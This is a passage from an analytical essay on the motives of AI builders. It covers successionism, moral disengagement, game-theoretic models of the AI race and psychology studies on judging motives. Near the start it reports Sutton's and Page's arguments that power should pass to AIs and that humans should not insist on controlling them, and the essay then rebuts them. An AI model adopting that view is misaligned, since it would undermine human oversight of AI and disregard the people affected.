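The most famous remark of this kind is one that Musk attributes to Google's co-founder Larry Page. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that the company exists essentially because of an argument he had with Page. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said Page called him a "specieist" for putting the survival of humanity above that of AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called it an "oft-told story", and Musk has an interest in telling it. But the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party, reported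 the same insult in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In Tegmark's account, Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free.

Richard Sutton has made the fullest public case. He is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to found reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by trial, error and reward. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" and a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued roughly as follows:

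1. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AIs, or to people enhanced by AI, and thinks we should welcome this. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AIs are minds that were designed and can be redesigned. He considers the change from one to the other a great stage in the history of the universe. In his view, people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, and good parents try to give their children sound values but don't insist on controlling them for life.

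The numbered steps are a prediction, and they would be just as true if the outcome were horrible. The last step is also doubtful, since the cleverest people seldom run governments, and AI safety researchers are trying to build machines that stay under human direction however clever they become. Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession depend on the comparison with children. But children don't usually take their parents' place by force. Most parents also chose to have children, whereas most people alive have not agreed to be succeeded by anything.

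### Is successionism a moral position?

Sutton cares how the future goes. He thinks the result would be better, and his reasons apply to himself as much as to anyone else. Page's reported insult, "speciesist", is also a moral accusation. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism" in the 1970s for giving an animal's suffering less weight merely because the animal isn't human. If an AI could suffer, the same argument would apply to it.

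It would not show that AIs should be in charge. Children's interests count fully, but it doesn't follow that children should govern. Nor would it cancel the interests of the people already here. A person can sincerely care about future machines and still not care how his work affects living people, just as a revolutionary can love humanity and be indifferent to the people killed in the revolution. So even if successionism is a moral position, the person who holds it may still have the indifference to living people that worries others.

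We can also judge successionists' motives by whether they want to know if AIs are conscious. If the case for AI succession rests on AIs having better or richer lives than ours, it depends on whether they have any experiences at all. If they feel nothing, nobody would benefit from humanity handing over the world. Someone who cares about the welfare of AIs therefore has a very strong reason to go slowly until researchers understand machine consciousness. A successionist who wants to hurry regardless probably has some other motive.

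By this standard, the two men Sun met are quite different. The man at the workshop made a moral claim, though a contemptuous one, when he said that AIs deserve the future more, and we would need to ask him what makes them deserving. The man on the walk only said what he found interesting. If he meant it, his lack of interest in what happens to people next year is plain indifference.

Neither Sutton's argument nor these remarks can explain why thousands of people work at frontier labs. But a few very influential people can matter out of proportion to their number, particularly if they help decide how much control to give an AI system.

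### How decent people stop feeling responsible

The psychologist Albert Bandura spent decades studying how people with ordinary consciences do harm. He argued that most of us avoid cruelty because we would condemn ourselves for it, but that we can switch off this self-condemnation for particular acts while otherwise keeping our standards. He called this moral disengagement.

In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues asked volunteers to punish other people's poor decisions with what they believed were electric shocks. The volunteers chose stronger shocks when they had overheard someone describe the recipients as "animalistic", and also when the shock level was the average of several people's choices rather than theirs alone. In 2005 Bandura and others surveyed staff in three American prisons that carried out executions. The executioners showed the most moral disengagement, and the staff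 who comforted the families of prisoners and victims showed the least.

No one appears to have published a similar study of a frontier lab, so we can only look for signs of Bandura's eight mechanisms in what people in AI have said.

- Moral justification: people present a harmful act as serving a worthy end. A researcher might say that she builds AI so that someone worse doesn't build it first. The labs' leaders say this often, but they would also say it if it were true.
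- Euphemistic labelling: mild words make the act easier to live with. Oppenheimer called hydrogen bombs "these objects" and "this stuff". In AI, "displacement" can mean millions of people losing their jobs. On the other hand, Anthropic's prospectus warns of existential risks in so many words.
- Advantageous comparison: people compare what they do with something worse. Each lab's founders compared themselves with a less careful rival, and some of those comparisons may have been fair.
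- Displacement of responsibility: someone else is making me do it. For a lab researcher, that might be a rival company, China or her own executives. Sun often heard about rivals.
- Diffusion of responsibility: so many people take part that nobody feels responsible. Hinton stressed that a large number of people developed AI together. If 500 people each brought it forward by a week, and their contributions added up, AI arrived almost ten years sooner, although each of them could truthfully call their own part small.
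- Disregarding the consequences: people avoid thinking about the harm or put it off. Hinton's admission that he left superintelligence for later is the best evidence for any of the eight, because it doesn't flatter him.
- Dehumanisation: people think of the victims as less than human. The man who called humans "monkeys" did this to the whole species, but he is one anonymous speaker.
- Blaming the victims: a researcher might say that people who lose their jobs should have learned to use AI. The lab researchers Sun interviewed showed little sign of this, and most admitted that they had no idea what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old.

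A serious limitation of the theory of moral disengagement here is that it assumes the act is wrong. A surgeon also justifies cutting people open by saying it serves a worthy end, and we don't call that disengagement. Before accusing an AI researcher of it, a critic has to show that she shouldn't be building AI, which is what they disagree about. A fairer test is whether she accepts the same reasoning from other people. If she works at Anthropic and thinks "someone else would have done it" is a feeble excuse from an engineer at xAI, she should find it feeble in her own case too.

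Moral disengagement is also evidence against indifference, because a person who doesn't care about the harm has no self-condemnation to suppress. Hinton would not have needed to console himself if he had been indifferent.

### What an indifferent researcher would do differently

Suppose Ines has joined the lab and is now frightened of AI but sure that nobody can stop it, and that her colleague Marek doesn't care about the consequences. Both are good at their jobs and tell journalists that AI is going to happen anyway, so an outsider who asks only whether they build AI can't tell them apart.

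Their smaller choices should differ. If the lab offers each of them two equally interesting projects at the same pay, and one would make models safer, Ines will choose that one and Marek will have no preference. If they find a fault the night before a release, Ines will report it even if that makes her unpopular, while Marek will do whatever the rules require. If governments start negotiating a real slowdown, Ines will be relieved to have been wrong, while Marek will mind only if it makes his job less enjoyable.

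Other behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems. A researcher who builds a bunker or hoards shares is afraid for herself but may not be afraid for anyone else. A researcher who never reads about the risks may not care, or may find them too awful to think about.

Hinton is frightened of AI and believes its development can't be stopped, but he still campaigns to make it safer. When he won the Nobel Prize, he said that the development of AI is "never going to be stopped", according to the University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reported that he still thought so in October 2026, but wanted companies to prove that a frontier model is safe before they release it, as drug makers must with a new medicine. The month before, he had addressed a briefing for US senators, according to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather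 of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reported that he firmly supported slowing AI down and was not convinced that companies should press on in case China gets there first.

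His career is also the nearest thing we have to the reverse removal test. In 2015 he expected AI to do harm, thought it was at least 55 years away, and kept working on it. By the end of 2024 he saw a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within about 4 to 19 years, and he was spending much of his time warning about it. He attributes the change to expecting it sooner. If he hadn't cared about other people in 2015, a shorter timetable would have given him little reason to behave differently. He had less to lose than most, though, since he left Google at 75 with his reputation made.

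Many researchers at the labs today expect superintelligence within years, so they can't tell themselves that the danger is half a century away. Their employers also publish warnings about it, so they would have to work quite hard not to think about the consequences. Fatalism is a more plausible explanation than indifference for most of them, but it became harder to defend in the autumn of 2026, when Altman and Amodei both called for limits on AI. A frightened researcher who had kept quiet only because she thought nothing could be done now has a proposal to support and bosses who say they want it. If she still does nothing, outsiders will have better grounds for calling her indifferent.

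## The view that competition explains more than character

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said it might be good for AI to arrive a little more slowly than he expected, so that society could get it right. Amodei, who expected it sooner, said he wished there were five to ten years before it arrived. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he couldn't, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He said "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce.

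If both men meant what they said, their wishes don't explain how fast their companies were moving. Some observers conclude that character matters little because competition sets the pace, and that much the same would happen if every chief executive were replaced with someone kinder or more frightened. The labs' history partly supports this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began as a more careful alternative and became one more competitor. But their founders all wanted to build AGI, so we can't tell from them what other people would have done in the same jobs.

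### A race between two companies

Suppose that two invented companies, Aster and Birch, compete for a market worth 100 points. Each decides once whether to go slowly or race.

- If both go slowly, they split the market equally and nothing goes wrong.
- If one races alone, it takes 80% of the market, but there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both companies with nothing.
- If both race, they split the market equally, and the chance of catastrophe is 16%.

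At first, Aster and Birch care only about profit. Aster can expect 50 points if both go slowly and 42 if both race, so it would prefer that both go slowly. But if Birch goes slowly, Aster can get 72 by racing. If Birch races, Aster gets 42 by racing too and only 18 by going slowly. Aster does better by racing whatever Birch does, and Birch is in the same position, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

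Now suppose Aster's leaders also care about the people a catastrophe would hurt, and count that harm as a loss on top of the lost profit. Aster's expected results change as follows.

| Extra loss from a catastrophe | Both go slowly | Only Aster races | Only Birch races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 72 | 18 | 42 |
| 300 | 50 | 42 | −12 | −6 |
| 500 | 50 | 22 | −32 | −38 |

Below 220 points, concern makes no difference to what Aster does. Its chief executive could believe that a catastrophe would do twice as much harm as winning the whole market would do good, and still race exactly as an indifferent person would.

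Between 220 and 400 points, Aster does best by copying Birch. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. At 300 points, Aster should race if it thinks there is more than a 57% chance that Birch will. Two companies that both want to go slowly can therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other to do so.

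Above 400 points, Aster goes slowly whatever Birch does. If Birch cares only about profit, it races anyway. Aster's restraint then cuts the risk from 16% to 10%, but Aster loses most of its market.

Anthropic has a 14-day waiting period, but Parekh notes that Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. This looks like the behaviour of a company in the middle range. A company would act this way if it were willing to wait longer when its rivals had to, or if it wanted a reputation for caution and doubted that the law would pass.

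### Which game are the labs playing?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race is a stag hunt. In its model, nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligent AI, and anyone who builds it either wins or destroys everyone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%, so by their own estimates an agreement to hold back could be stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites similar work on rival countries that calls the race a "trust dilemma".

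The result depends on how the labs' leaders weigh winning against doom. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that superintelligence could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who hopes for that may value getting superintelligence soon so highly that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. So we can't tell which game the labs are playing without knowing something about their leaders' motives.

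Companies also make these choices repeatedly and can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. What happens depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike. If the hazard is constant while AI is ahead of safety, the two cutoffs are:

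- (1 − g)(α − β), below which the firms can't sustain a safe pace;
- (1 − g)α, above which racing at all times is no longer stable.

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Between the cutoffs, the same two firms could settle into either racing or pacing. With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research at half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research reached nine-tenths of top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger would be enough to slow the firms down.

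In this model, greedy companies slow down if the danger to their own profits is large enough, even if they stay just as greedy. Competition also matters less in the model than people usually claim, because in the middle range it doesn't determine on its own whether the companies race.

### More teams, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of how several teams might cut corners. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a level of caution from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus caution builds AI first. Its level of caution is the probability that its AI turns out well, and otherwise there is a disaster.

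Teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value they put on a rival's success depends on their "enmity", ranging from as good as their own success at zero enmity to as bad as a disaster at full enmity. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a level of caution equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, or complete safety if the result is more than 1.

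With a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, because each team has less chance of winning and so less to lose by skimping on safety. Information usually raises the risk too, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp. But when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, since only weak teams skimp on safety and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. And when capability and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's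 capabilities than to know only their own.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about information. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to speed up when both have been going slowly. The conclusions differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions only once and can't punish a rival that cheats. Labs respond to each other's releases every few months, so openness probably helps them slow down more than the older model suggests.

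Other economists have found that adding competitors can push firms into a race they would be better off without. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts more into speed, and beyond a critical number each firm keeps racing even though it can expect reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

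Enmity is an attitude, so motives matter even in models like these, which people often cite to show the opposite. A team that doesn't mind who succeeds gains nothing by cutting corners. Believing "better us than them" raises enmity, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that makes everyone less careful. At Davos, Amodei said that if the race were only between him and Hassabis, he was very confident they could work it out.

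### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how 338 people behaved in such a race. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the leader at the end won a prize of 100 units. But the more often a winner had chosen unsafe development, the more likely they were to lose everything, with a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%.

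The researchers had planned to test whether people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% rather than 60%, and whether people more willing to take risks would play less safely. They found no significant evidence of either. Further analysis showed that people responded to their rivals. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the participant's odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Participants who fell behind also tended to take more risks.

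These results fit the view that circumstances matter more than character, with some qualifications. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis that produced them. People who began with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later, which suggests that some lasting difference between people mattered. The researchers measured only one trait, attitude to risk. An unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment can't show whether people who care more about others would race less.

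### Money and promotion

Labs also compete for capital. Sutskever told jurors in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that progress in AI requires "a big computer" (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). In 2018 Musk had warned his co-founders that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Donors were unlikely to give that much. Although most people at Microsoft were very sceptical, the company eventually invested billions, partly because it wanted a way to compete with Google's AI research.

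O'Brien concludes that people still dispute how far profit motivated OpenAI's change of structure, but that costs clearly limited its options. The costs limited OpenAI only because its leaders wanted to stay at the frontier. A group content to study smaller models or advise governments could have remained a nonprofit.

Once a lab has raised the money, it has to keep growing. Amodei told the Davos audience that more computing power makes better models and better models bring in more revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025. A lab that skips a generation of models may lose the income that would have paid for the next. Even founders who control the votes, and so can ignore investors' views, still need investors who are willing to buy more shares.

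Competition may also affect who rises. Suppose half of a lab's junior staff are eager to race and half are hesitant. At each level, the lab promotes 30% of the eager and 20% of the hesitant, because the eager ship more products. After four promotions, 84% of those who remain are eager, although nobody has changed their mind. These figures are invented, and no study has measured this effect at a frontier lab. If it occurs, people at the top tend to be eager to race because competition selected for that trait. The effect would explain the character of hired executives better than that of founders, who did not rise through promotion.

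### "If I leave, someone else does it"

Individual researchers can make the structural argument about themselves. Suppose Ines works at a lab with 1,000 equally productive researchers. If she quit and the lab didn't replace her, its next year of progress would take about nine hours longer. If it replaced her after two months with someone 90% as productive, the delay would be about two hours.

Losing a star would delay a lab for longer. Suppose a colleague is responsible for 5% of the lab's progress, and after six months the lab finds a replacement who is half as good. The delay is then about two weeks. That is still short, but if twenty such people left several labs at once, the companies would be competing for the same few replacements and may not be able to replace them all, even if they could replace any one of them.

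The calculation also leaves out what people do in their jobs. Ines might report a dangerous fault that her replacement would ignore, which could matter far more than two hours of progress. That is a reason to stay, provided she really would report it. It also matters where her replacement would come from, because hiring from a rival lab would slow that lab down, while hiring from a safety institute would leave a gap there.

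Even if the argument is right about the consequences, it can't explain why anyone builds AI, because removing one of Ines's reasons to refuse the job doesn't give her a motive for taking it.

### Researchers who are hard to replace

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) quotes two academics with different views of the AI race. Carl Tobias, a law professor, said AI is likely to continue "even if it isn't OpenAI". Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, said the trial was a reminder that a "remarkably small group" of people, and the rivalries between them, still do much to shape AI's future. Both can be right, because a few people can greatly affect a race that is hard to stop.

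Employees have some of that influence. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best researchers are so scarce that companies can't easily ignore them. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers say they helped push the company away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI investor told Curi that the heads of AI companies must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best people, so competition for staff can favour caution.

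OpenAI says its policy follows from what it sees in its technology. Curi adds that executives were also responding to a political backlash, and that OpenAI has fired employees it accused of mishandling sensitive information. So researchers have leverage, but it isn't clear how much of the change they caused.

They also have leverage when they choose an employer, as Amodei's story about recruits suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices to seem a good fit, which would mislead rival companies about what recruits want. He also argues that a company can set a good example from second place. If so, Anthropic doesn't need to lead the race to influence its rivals.

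### Decisions the game leaves open

The models take the number of competitors as given, but somebody had to decide to found each lab. Competition can't explain that decision, because the founders weren't yet in the race and so couldn't be losing it.

A lab's leaders also decide what to do when they are ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team far enough ahead can take full precautions and still win. A real lab in that position can use its lead to work on safety or try to extend it. Its founders also choose the company's structure, which determines who can overrule them when caution becomes expensive.

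Some steps don't depend on rivals. In September Amodei described a plan with three parts: Anthropic would let in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, companies in democracies would agree on limits together, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Evaluators can reassure rivals that a company is keeping its promises, which is what players in a stag hunt need. Public statements can also help. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the appeal by 1,171 lab employees, partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

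People who want to slow AI development can still disagree about who should go first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the risk won't become very small without many years of slowdown, which would probably require a deal with China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the offer is serious, and to resume only if talks fail, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree partly about what China would do, which can't be determined from the game.

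Lobbying is the most revealing of these decisions because it can change the rules for everyone. A chief executive who says that rivals force him to race can't use that excuse to oppose a law that would slow those rivals too. He can say that the law wouldn't bind China, or that it is badly written, and sometimes he will be right. But if he opposes every version of the law, competition no longer explains his opposition.

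## How well outsiders, and the builders themselves, can judge motives

When a chief executive opposes every law that would slow his rivals, critics tend to suspect greed, and he will probably say that the laws were badly written. For decades, psychologists have studied how people judge other people's motives and their own, mostly with students and online volunteers, and people make mistakes in both.

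### How much money moves other people

In 1998 Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked American students whether they would give blood. For no payment, 63% said yes, and for $15, 73% did, a difference small enough to be chance. The students guessed that 32% of their peers would give blood for nothing and 62% would for $15. They therefore expected payment to increase the number of willing donors by 30 in every 100, while their own answers showed an increase of about 10. Miller and Ratner also found that people overestimate how much smoking habits determine opinions about smoking rules.

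Lyu, Ho and colleagues repeated both studies with 800 Americans and 799 Britons in *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (2021) and got the same results. Participants overestimated self-interest by about 0.6 standard deviations for blood donation and 0.8 for smoking, which psychologists consider medium to large.

But these studies compare guesses about other people with what those people say they would do. Only about 3% of people give blood, which means many of the 63% overstated their own willingness. Rewards have more effect on real donors than the students' answers suggest. *Rewarding Altruism?*, a field experiment, found that people gave more blood when offered rewards, and even more when the rewards were larger. According to Medical Xpress (2013), a $5 gift card made past donors 26% more likely to give, and a $10 card 52%. Money can also discourage donors. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*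 (2008), an offer of 50 Swedish kronor, about $7, cut the number of women who came forward by almost half and made no significant difference among men.

In a 2000 study, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students about an upcoming charity flower sale. Of those students, 83% said they would buy a flower, and on average they guessed that 56% of their peers would. In the end, 43% did. The students overestimated their peers by 13 percentage points and themselves by 40, so in this case their more cynical guess, the one about their peers, was more accurate.

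Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, relays Epley and Dunning's suggestion for reconciling the two findings. People may judge others' selfishness fairly well when the gain or loss is immediate, but overestimate it when the gain is remote. If that holds at AI labs, an outsider is more likely to be right in guessing that a researcher will take a large signing bonus than that her shares explain her opinion about the risk of extinction.

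### Why people expect the worst

Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *“Naive cynicism” in everyday theories of responsibility assessment*, asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide up responsibility for good and bad things they had done together, and to guess how the others would divide it. People claimed too much responsibility for both the good and the bad, probably because everyone remembers their own part best. But they expected their partners to claim the credit and dodge the blame. A husband who overestimates both how much of the cooking he does and how many of the arguments he starts is probably misremembering rather than boasting.

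The same suspicion appears in experiments in which one player hands money to a stranger, who can share the proceeds or keep them. Ylikoski reports that 80% to 90% of the strangers typically share, while players expect only 45% to 60% to share. Players learn whether a stranger is honest only if they hand over the money, so those who wrongly refuse never discover their mistake. Outsiders get similarly lopsided information about AI companies. Journalists report it when a lab breaks a safety promise, but probably nobody outside hears about it when an executive turns down a profitable but reckless product in a private meeting.

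*When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse*, a study of about 1,000 people during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that participants thought they had limited their contacts much more than their peers had. They also said they had done it slightly more to protect others than themselves, and that their peers had done it slightly more to protect themselves. These differences in motive were only about a tenth of a point on the rating scale, so the study is better evidence that people think they behave well than that they think others are selfish.

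People may also make themselves sound more selfish than they are. Miller (2001) argued in *The norm of self-interest* that people in Western cultures believe self-interest does and should drive behaviour, so they talk as though they care about money more than they do. Listeners question noble reasons more than selfish ones, which sound honest. A young engineer who tells friends that she joined a lab for the shares might therefore be hiding her idealism. Ylikoski thinks the idea is promising but notes that other theories explain some of the same experiments.

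### Are cynics cleverer?

Cynical explanations can also make the person who offers them look clever. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) described two people to 195 Americans, one who thought most people selfish and one who thought most people kind, and asked which of the two should do various tasks. On average, participants gave the cynic 70% of the intellectual tasks, such as solving a maths problem, but only 6% of the social ones, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. The preference for the cynic on intellectual tasks was weaker, at 56%, when the researchers called the other person's views "positive" rather than "idealistic". German students and British adults also expected cynics to do better at intellectual tasks.

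But more cynical people tend to score lower on tests of ability. Among 9,197 German adults, the correlation between cynicism and a combined measure of reasoning, reading, mathematics, science and computer skills was −0.25. In a group of 879 young Germans, those who had scored higher on an ability test at 16 to 18 were less cynical up to seven years later. Across 30 countries and about 192,000 people, cynicism had an average correlation of −0.16 with both literacy and numeracy.

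These correlations were modest and varied by country. The relationship was strong in Denmark, which has little corruption, and weak in Russia, which has a lot. Stavrova and Ehlebracht concluded that able people become cynical where cynicism is warranted, while the least able are cynical everywhere. So the study can't settle whether cynicism about AI companies is warranted, but it gives readers a reason not to assume that a cynical account of Altman or Amodei is the more sophisticated one.

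### Good deeds that also pay

AI companies that claim a mission and also make a fortune provoke a particular kind of distrust. Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, asked people to judge a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. They rated his morality 4.75 out of 9 when she worked at a homeless shelter and 5.62 when she worked at a coffee shop, so they thought worse of him when his selfishly motivated work also helped the homeless. People who read both versions rated him about the same in each.

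In another experiment, a shop owner wanted good publicity. Some participants read that he had given millions to charity to get it, and others that he had spent the money on advertising. Participants rated the donor lower, at 5.70 against 6.34. But when the researchers reminded participants of what else he could have done with the money, the donor scored 6.53 and the advertiser 5.49. Newman and Cain suggest that people compare a self-interested donor with a purely generous one, but don't think to compare an advertiser with a donor.

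In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) repeated the shop-owner experiment with 501 Americans. They found a larger gap, 5.28 against 6.76, which again reversed after the reminder. Participants also thought the donor was more deceptive than the advertiser.

This bias could lead people to judge Anthropic more harshly than a company that builds equally dangerous AI and claims only to sell software. A fair critic would compare Anthropic both with a lab whose motives are purely selfless and with one that cares only about sales. Still, the suspicion has some basis, because a company that claims to act for humanity is asking for trust, and its claim could be false. *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, which reports six experiments with 4,732 people, argues that people want to reserve praise for good deeds that require sacrifice. Participants stopped judging someone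 more harshly for benefiting from a good deed when he was open about what he stood to gain. People also don't object to every benefit. *Selfish or Selfless?* (2014) found that they judged people who do good for the pleasure of it differently from those who do it for money or reputation.

### What people know about their own reasons

Builders may also misjudge their own motives. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but about 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. When the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson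 concluded that people explain their own choices much as a stranger would, by picking a cause that sounds plausible.

Critics replied that no shopper could have noticed an effect that shows up only when someone compares many shoppers. But in 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues found the same kind of invented reason in individuals. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many then explained their choice by pointing to features of the face they had rejected.

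People can do better with help. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues had an interviewer guide participants through how they had made their choice before asking for their reasons. These participants noticed 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% for participants without this help. Choosing a face takes seconds and matters little, while a researcher may spend months deciding whether to join a lab. She probably knows more about her reasons than the shoppers did about theirs, but she also has a much stronger incentive to prefer a flattering answer.

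Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people judge evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of students bargained over a lawsuit. Both students in a pair read the same evidence, and each could earn a bonus by correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. Of the pairs who learned which side they would represent before reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned it afterwards. Knowing their side first had apparently changed how the students read the evidence.

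A researcher who first studies the arguments about AI risk after joining a lab is like the students who already knew their side. Amodei, by contrast, was working on AI risk years before he had a company of his own to defend.

Critics suspect that the labs believe someone worse would build AI because the belief is convenient, but its usefulness is not enough reason to assume it is self-serving. In 2015 Rafael Di Tella and colleagues reported an experiment in which people who could take more money from a partner came to think worse of that partner, much as a lab might talk itself into distrusting its rivals. A later replication with a larger sample did not find the effect, and if anything found the opposite.

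People also don't easily notice their own bias. *Bias in bias recognition* found that people expect prior beliefs to sway others but not themselves. In one of its studies, 1,009 people read short stories in which two characters had different prior opinions, for example about whether a colleague was nice or mean, and some readers imagined themselves as one of the characters. Critics of the labs have prior opinions too, so the finding applies to them as much as to the labs' researchers.

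### Hidden motives

Kevin Simler, a writer and software engineer, and the economist Robin Hanson went further in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They argue that people hide their selfish motives from themselves:

1. People compete for allies, mates and status, but groups punish those who do it too openly.
2. It therefore pays to present selfish acts as generous ones.
3. People who know they are lying may give themselves away, while those who believe their own story don't.
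4. So evolution favoured minds that keep some selfish motives out of awareness.

One argument that people misjudge their own motives rests mostly on evidence that institutions serve their official purposes badly. Donors seldom check whether a charity works, for example, which makes more sense if they partly want to look generous. On this view, an AI researcher could sincerely say that she wants to cure cancer while mainly seeking admiration.

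The argument plausibly explains why people have certain feelings, but it doesn't follow that the feelings are fake. Parental love evolved because it helped parents' genes survive, yet a father who sits up all night with a sick child isn't secretly thinking about his genes. Without that love he would go to bed, so by the removal test love is his motive.

The theory that people hide selfish motives from themselves applies to everyone. If builders hide their ambition, their critics may hide the pleasure they take in bringing down the powerful, and safety campaigners may hide their wish to be the ones who saved the world. Selfishness shared by all these groups can't explain why only some of them build AI. A hidden motive can also explain generous acts as easily as selfish ones, so a critic who uses the theory should say in advance what behaviour would count against it.

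### Does wealth corrupt?

Some critics think money itself changes people, which would matter now that hundreds of Anthropic's employees have made more than $100 million. The best-known evidence is a set of seven studies that Paul Piff and colleagues published in 2012. In one, observers watched 152 cars at a pedestrian crossing in the San Francisco Bay Area. Almost half the drivers of the most expensive cars failed to stop for someone waiting to cross, while all the drivers of the cheapest cars stopped. In a laboratory study, students led to feel high-ranking took about twice as many sweets from a jar meant for children. In another, richer adults were more likely to lie about dice rolls to improve their chance of winning a $50 prize.

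The psychologist Gregory Francis soon pointed out that seven successes out of seven was suspiciously good for studies of that size, even if the effect was real. The wider field has similar problems. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) examined results from 99 articles and expected few of them to replicate.

Larger studies have often found the reverse. In 2015 Martin Korndörfer and colleagues analysed surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries, some with tens of thousands of respondents. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity, gave a larger share of their income and volunteered more. In 2020 two preregistered attempts to repeat an earlier study by Piff failed to reproduce its finding that poorer people were more generous.

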